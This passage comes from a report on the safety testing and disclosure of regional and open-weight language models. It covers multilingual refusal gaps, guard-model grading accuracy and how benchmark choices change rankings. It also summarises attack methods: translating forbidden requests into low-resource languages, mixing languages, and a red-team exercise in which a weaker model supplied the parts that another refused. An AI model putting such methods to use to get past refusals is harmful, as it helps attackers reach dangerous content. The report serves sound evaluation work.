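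Anthropic has disclosed more in the past. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, included supplementary safety results in an appendix. A third-party summary of that appendix, *Section 8*, reports minimal differences across the seven tested languages. This is good evidence for those seven, but it doesn't extend to languages with less training data, where refusals are most likely to fail, as GPT-4o mini's did in Yoruba.

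Frontier developers know that safety training is weaker in some languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for these companies, describes how attackers translate a forbidden request into a language where safety training is weakest, and warns about prompts that mix languages. It recommends testing language and culture both separately and together, because a model can pass a translated test and then fail when the same request depends on local idioms or social norms.

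Native speakers had already written culturally specific prompts for SEA-SafeguardBench and the Aya Red-teaming dataset before the Forum published its brief.

Testing is also only half of what the survey counted. Anthropic's summary of its training gives no details of safety training by language, and its account of outside attacks doesn't mention languages. OpenAI's and Google's results by language are marked "not checked", so it is unclear whether the wider industry has caught up. The gap has narrowed for Arabic and Hindi, but these documents don't show that it has for Thai, Burmese, Swahili or Yoruba.

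### Open base models and Cohere

Regional builders are a closer match for the publishers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, which release open-weight models that regional builders adapt. Comparing a regional builder with Anthropic can be unfair, because Anthropic hosts its models and sells access to them.

Frontier developers have a more mixed record. In 2025 Fortune reported criticism of Google's short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and of Meta's card for the open-weight Llama 4, which was similar in length and detail. A Google spokesperson said the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that this could leave fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model, without results of their own. Regional builders face the same problem, except that they fine-tune a model made by another organization.

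Google DeepMind now puts full results on dangerous capabilities in separate safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to provide only "essential information", including the model's limits and safety performance. A short card can work well if it links to the full results. AI Singapore could similarly link its chat models' cards to the tests its staff helped run.

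Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* comes in pre-trained and chat versions and supports more than 140 languages, which makes it attractive to anyone building a regional model. The safety tests for Gemma 4, for Qwen, and for the rest of the Llama family were not checked for this report.

Alibaba, Meta and Google, which publish base models, have each released guard models, but most regional builders have not. Outside testers used several of these guard models to grade regional models. AI Singapore has since released its own, SEA-Guard, so its disclosures look less unusual by this measure.

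Cohere falls between the two groups. Like the frontier developers, it trains its own base models, sells commercial ones and has a company-wide safety framework. Its 2025 framework distinguishes the risks of business AI from those of smartphone assistants. This is a reasonable starting point, because a contract summarizer and a chatbot for teenagers can cause very different harms.

The distinction fits open-weight models less well. Cohere can learn what a business customer plans to do and set conditions in a contract, but once somebody downloads Tiny Aya, Cohere can't tell whether they use it as an office tool or as a companion for a fourteen-year-old. Tiny Aya's published tests are among the best for any regional model, but they resemble a good academic evaluation more than a frontier system card. The main text of its report describes no human red-teaming, and nothing discussed here shows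 that Cohere tested it for dangerous capabilities.

### Is the frontier standard right for small models?

There is a good case for exempting regional developers from much of this testing. Frontier developers test whether their models can help with weapons and cyberattacks because those models may be the first that can. A 7B Arabic model is very unlikely to be the first, and anyone who wants such help can choose from many stronger open models. On a budget as small as Latam-GPT's, paying biologists to study the model's capabilities would use money that could go towards better data or addressing harms its users are much more likely to encounter.

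Frontier developers don't publish safety reports for every model. Fortune reported that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", so it would be odd to demand more from a public research centre in Santiago.

Even a weak model can hurt someone by giving bad advice about a pregnancy, answering a suicidal teenager cruelly or writing a convincing scam message in local slang. Testing before release also matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, which the company can fix quickly.

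In Anthropic's red-teaming, Trajectory Labs produced a working attack in four sessions, and each time it needed a weaker model to supply the critical parts that Fable wouldn't. A model that rarely refuses can therefore be useful to an attacker even if it couldn't have planned the attack. Any compliant open model would probably do, so this isn't a strong argument against regional models in particular. Anthropic also expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help.

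The case for exempting regional developers from capability tests also weakens as their models get larger. The largest Jais 3 model has 375 billion parameters, and the largest SEA-LION v4.8 model has 120 billion.

The frontier standard includes expensive capability tests and cheaper refusal tests, which should be judged separately. Developers who adapt an existing model can rely on some of the base model's capability testing, because more training on Spanish news and law is unlikely to teach it much about making viruses. They can't rely on the base model's refusal scores in the same way, since fine-tuning can easily change how a model responds to harmful requests. A developer on a public budget could reasonably rely on Meta's or Google's capability tests and still owe its users refusal tests of the adapted model.

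The second would take a regional builder little work. Manacá's final comparison used only about 400 prompts. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours are less than two weeks' work for one person, although a skilled attacker who writes in Burmese or Hausa would be harder to find than one who writes in English. A regional builder could run harmful and harmless prompts on its own model and the base model, with and without a system prompt, and publish the results for each language. Those results would be more informative for users in those languages than anything in Anthropic's 200 pages.

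## How far can the published safety scores be trusted?

When two models' published safety scores differ widely, they are a fair guide to which model is safer, but they don't reliably show how often either one gives unsafe answers. Most refusal tests that a regional builder could afford use a judge or guard model to grade the answers, and some widely used graders miss most unsafe answers.

### Checking the grader

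To check a grader, researchers ask people to label a sample of answers, run the grader on the same sample and compare the labels. Two figures matter most:

Accuracy = answers labelled correctly / all answers

Recall = unsafe answers flagged / all unsafe answers

A safety grader can have high accuracy and still miss most unsafe answers if the test contains mostly safe ones. Abdelnasser and colleagues checked Qatar's FanarGuard on 120 answers, 24 of which people had labelled unsafe. FanarGuard graded 101 correctly, an accuracy of 84.17%, but flagged only 7 of the 24 unsafe answers. A grader that called everything safe would have got 96 right, or 80%. FanarGuard's five-answer lead over this always-safe baseline is not statistically significant. The sample was also small enough that FanarGuard's true recall, the share of unsafe answers it catches, could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to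 49%.

The same team used 1,440 answers, 610 of them unsafe, to check the graders that produced its main results. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Grader | Accuracy | Always-safe baseline | Recall | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 84.7% | 57.6% | 89.0% | 153 of 830 |
| Majority of the three guards | 67.8% | 57.6% | 28.5% | 28 of 830 |
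| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 57.6% | 23.4% | 32 of 830 |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 57.6% | 6.7% | 21 of 830 |
| FanarGuard, separate sample | 84.2% | 80.0% | 29.2% | 2 of 96 |

Qwen3Guard and FanarGuard have nearly the same accuracy, but Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten unsafe answers and FanarGuard only about three in ten. A majority vote of three guards did much worse than Qwen3Guard alone, because the two weak guards could outvote it.

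Accuracy can also make a useful grader look bad. On answers about child sexual exploitation, Qwen3Guard caught 29 of 33 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 31 of 87 safe ones, for an accuracy of 70.8%. A grader that called every answer safe would score 72.5%, but few operators would prefer it because it would miss all the unsafe answers.

The human labels aren't perfect either. The two annotators agreed on 85.8% of answers before a third person settled the rest, and Qwen3Guard matched the final labels about as often. Qwen3Guard was less accurate at identifying refusals (72.6%), so SalamahBench's refusal rates, such as 80.0% for ALLaM 2, are less reliable than its attack success rates.

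### Why 89% recall may be too generous

The team chose the 1,440 answers so that roughly half had been flagged by at least one guard. This was reasonable, because a random sample would have contained few unsafe answers to learn from. But in the full test the guards judged the great majority of answers safe, so the unsafe answers they missed make up a larger share of the full test than of the sample.

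A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Qwen3Guard passed 744 answers in the sample, and people had labelled 67 of them (9%) unsafe. In the full test of ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1, it passed about 132,000 answers. If 9% of those were unsafe as well, it missed about 12,000. It flagged about 16,600 answers, of which about 13,000 would be truly unsafe at the sample's rate of false alarms. Recall would then be:

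13,000 / (13,000 + 12,000) = 52%

This may overstate the problem, because the sample has too many answers that only another guard model flagged, and it gives every category of harm equal weight, which the full test doesn't. Still, the published attack success rates for all three models are probably too low.

A weak grader also makes models look more alike than they are. The share of answers it flags is:

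flagged share = recall × unsafe share + false-alarm rate × safe share

Suppose a grader catches 23% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones, and two models give unsafe answers 10% and 20% of the time. The grader flags 5.9% of the first model's answers and 7.8% of the second's. The second model gives unsafe answers twice as often, but a reader would see a gap of about two points and might reasonably attribute it to chance.

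### Are newer judges better?

The most discouraging result is for GPT-4o, which many researchers have used as a judge. In the Arabic red-teaming study ASAS, Abed and colleagues found that it was about 50% accurate and flagged only about 22% of the answers that people had marked unsafe. The study doesn't report how accurate a grader would be if it called every answer safe, but the seven models tested gave safe answers 52% of the time on average. If GPT-4o graded all seven, it was no more accurate than such a grader, and it must have wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe answers. Its labels would then have barely distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones.

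The Jais 2 team reported the opposite problem, that GPT-4o flagged too many harmless answers. Both reports can be true, because a judge can miss harmful answers and also flag harmless ones. The tests also differed, since ASAS consists of attacks that people had refined until they worked, while the Jais team used a checklist to grade answers about Arab politics.

Some newer guard models are clearly better. Qwen3Guard's recall in Arabic is far above GPT-4o's in ASAS, even after a generous discount for the way the sample was chosen, though the two graded different answers. In the seven Southeast Asian languages of SEA-SafeguardBench, Tasawong and colleagues also found Qwen3Guard the best of the guards they tested at grading answers. These are its AUPRC scores and those of two of its rivals, with the score that random guessing would get:

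| Guard | General harms | Harder cultural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 86.8 | 64.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 77.2 | 53.6 |
| Random guessing | about 42 | about 39 |

Being newer isn't enough, however. Llama Guard 4 did worse than the version it replaced on both sets, by about ten points each time.

Llama Guard 3 also graded the SEA-LION chat models on general harms. In a separate check using harmful prompts, it labeled 41% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 4% of the safe answers. Since most answers were safe, even that 4% rate could add many false alarms. SEA-LION v4's unsafe share of 5.7% could therefore be too high or too low.

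AI Singapore's SEA-Guard models may be better than some other guards at judging how serious a harm is. The SEA-Guard paper compares guards' scores with human ratings of severity. On this test, which SEA-Guard's developers wrote, its scores tracked the human ratings more closely than those of Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which tended to underrate the most serious cases.

Abdelnasser and colleagues asked three models built for Arabic to sort Arabic answers into refusals, safe, controversial and unsafe. Karnak 1 was right 59.3% of the time, ALLaM 2 51.3% and Fanar 2 47.0%. These figures aren't comparable with Qwen3Guard's 84.7%, because sorting into four groups is harder than sorting into two. The greater concern is that a judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model's answers it was grading. Fanar 2 was right about 65.6% of Karnak's answers but only 38.3% of its own, so errors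 like these could easily distort a ranking.

Specialised guards have improved for Arabic and Southeast Asian languages, but it is much less clear that general-purpose judges have. The Jais 2 team switched to GPT-5 as a judge without publishing how closely its ratings match those of human readers, and the researchers who tested models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin considered automatic judges too unreliable to replace people.

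### Choices that change the result

Even a perfect grader would leave the testers with decisions to make, and several of these can change which model comes first.

How two models compare can depend on whether "controversial" answers count as unsafe. In MSA, Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R tied on the strict attack success rate, which counts them as unsafe. But almost half of Fanar's flagged answers were only controversial, compared with about a quarter of Falcon's, so Fanar looks safer under the loose count. The other two guard models disagree about the order, so these results don't show which model is safer. The 84.7% accuracy figure also applies only to the strict count. Human annotators had trouble with the middle category too, and their agreement fell from 85.8% to 78.1% when they could use a third label.

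A similar choice has an even larger effect in the Southeast Asian test. Of about 3,000 responses to the harder cultural prompts, annotators labelled only 172 harmful. They labelled another 984 sensitive, and the test counts those as harmful too, which raises the harmful share from about 6% to about 39%. A guard model's score on this set therefore depends mostly on whether it treats sensitive subjects the way the annotators did.

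Two testers who use the same guard could also publish quite different rates for the same model if they set different cut-offs for flagging an answer. Many developers flag an answer when the guard gives it at least a 50% chance of being harmful, but Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B struck the best balance between misses and false alarms at a cut-off of around 10%.

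Translated prompts tend to give better scores than prompts that native speakers wrote. This is usually taken as a problem of language, but the English versions of the Southeast Asian prompts suggest that the subject matters more:

| Share of unsafe answers | General harms, English | Local culture, English | Local culture, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 4.7% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
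| GPT-4.1 | 1.1% | 13.3% | 18.2% |

SEA-LION's share of unsafe responses rose by about seven points when the English prompts covered local harms instead of general ones, and by about four more when the prompts were in regional languages. The three columns used different judge models, so the exact split is uncertain. But a builder who only translates a general English test into Thai will probably miss the larger part of the problem.

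A model's safety score can depend as much on the mix of attacks as on the mix of subjects. In ASAS, two kinds of attack that are spread over several messages make up 46% of the prompts, and they were the least effective. Direct requests make up only 11%. Jais 30B answered safely 49% of the time overall but only 26% of the time on direct requests, so a test made up entirely of direct requests would have nearly halved its score. SalamahBench, by contrast, sends each prompt as a single message and leaves longer conversations to future work.

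A system prompt alone can change how models rank on safety. On the three parts of the Arabic LLM Safeguard benchmark, Fanar 1 averaged 94.9% safe answers and Jais 2 70B averaged 88.3%. With its safety prompt, Jais 2 70B averaged 95.6%, which would have ranked first. The comparison isn't fair, because *Jais 2* gives no results for rival models with the same prompt. An operator planning to use a safety prompt would need those results.

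Finally, the testers have to decide whether political balance is a form of safety. Two of the five scores in the Jais 2 average measure political answers. Jais 2 8B ranks fourth of 21 smaller models on that average. Without those two scores, its average falls from 87.9 to 84.7 and its rank drops to eleventh, although three of the models above it lead by less than 0.2 points. A government ministry might care a great deal about political answers, but a bank that wants a chatbot to refuse requests for help with fraud would be better served by the ranking that leaves them out.

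### Which rankings survive

The clearest result to survive all this is that Fanar 1 9B answers harmful Arabic requests more safely than Jais 2 8B.

| Test | Grader | Fanar 1 9B | Jais 2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard benchmark, general harms, safe answers | GPT-5 | 88.15% | 80.78% |
| SalamahBench in MSA, strict ASR | Qwen3Guard | 5.6% | 24.3% |

The Jais team published the first result even though a rival model scored better. Fanar 1 also did better in all five categories of general harm in that test and in all 12 groups of prompts in SalamahBench, including the mixed one. Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard rank the models in the same order as Qwen3Guard, so the result doesn't depend on one grader.

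The two tests aren't fully independent, because SalamahBench takes some of its prompts from the Safeguard benchmark. But it also draws on other datasets, and the graders were different.

Grading errors are also unlikely to explain the gap. In the human-labelled sample, 22% of the answers that Qwen3Guard flagged were false alarms. If the same share of its flags on Jais 2 were wrong and all its flags on Fanar 1 were right, Jais 2's rate would still be 19%, more than three times Fanar 1's. The main uncertainty is that the labelled answers came from Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1, and Qwen3Guard could make different mistakes on other models.

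The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Jais 2's share of unsafe responses is 1.6 times Fanar's in the builders' test and 4.3 times in SalamahBench. The result also doesn't show that Fanar 1 is the better assistant, because it refused many harmless prompts in the Beirut study and there is no comparable figure for Jais 2.

ALLaM's lead over the second-generation Fanar is also fairly well supported. It appears in both QCRI's own tests and SalamahBench, although QCRI tested an earlier release of ALLaM. ALLaM and Fanar 1 are much harder to rank, because the Jais 3 team and the Beirut researchers put them in opposite orders on the same harmful AraSafe prompts.

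Most of the published safety scores for SEA-LION, Tiny Aya and Manacá come from each model's developer or people with ties to it, and no second group has repeated the same comparison.

### What a comparable test would need

Developers already test one another's models, as the Jais and Fanar reports show, so a common test would mainly require agreement on what to hold constant and what to publish.

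To compare the models fairly, testers would have to give them all the same prompts and record each model's exact version, settings and system prompt. They would run each model once without a system prompt and once with a shared safety prompt, and builders could add a third run with their own prompt. If a model was adapted from another, the base model should answer the same prompts too.

The prompts should include harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, some translated and some written by native speakers, with an English version of each. Arabic prompts would need to cover dialects and Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters) as well as Modern Standard Arabic. Part of the set should stay private, so that developers can't train for it as the Jais 2 team did for the Safeguard benchmark. Multi-turn conversations need a separate score, as do political questions, so that readers can leave them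 out.

About 400 harmful prompts per language would be enough for a useful overall figure. At an attack success rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. That is small enough to distinguish Fanar 1 easily from Jais 2, but not from Falcon H1R. Comparing individual categories of harm would take many more prompts.

People would then have to check the grader in every language and on every model's answers. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within ten points, they would need around 60 unsafe answers. If 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, that takes a random sample of about 1,200. At a minute per answer, each annotator would spend 20 hours reading. Testers could save time by selecting answers that a guard has flagged, but they would also need to read some that no guard flagged and weight the results to match the full test.

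Along with the scores, testers should publish the grader's recall and false-alarm rate, the always-safe baseline, the strict and loose counts, and the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. They should also release the graded answers, at least to other researchers. A second group could then run a better grader on the same answers a year later and work out how much of a model's improvement came from the model rather than the new grader.
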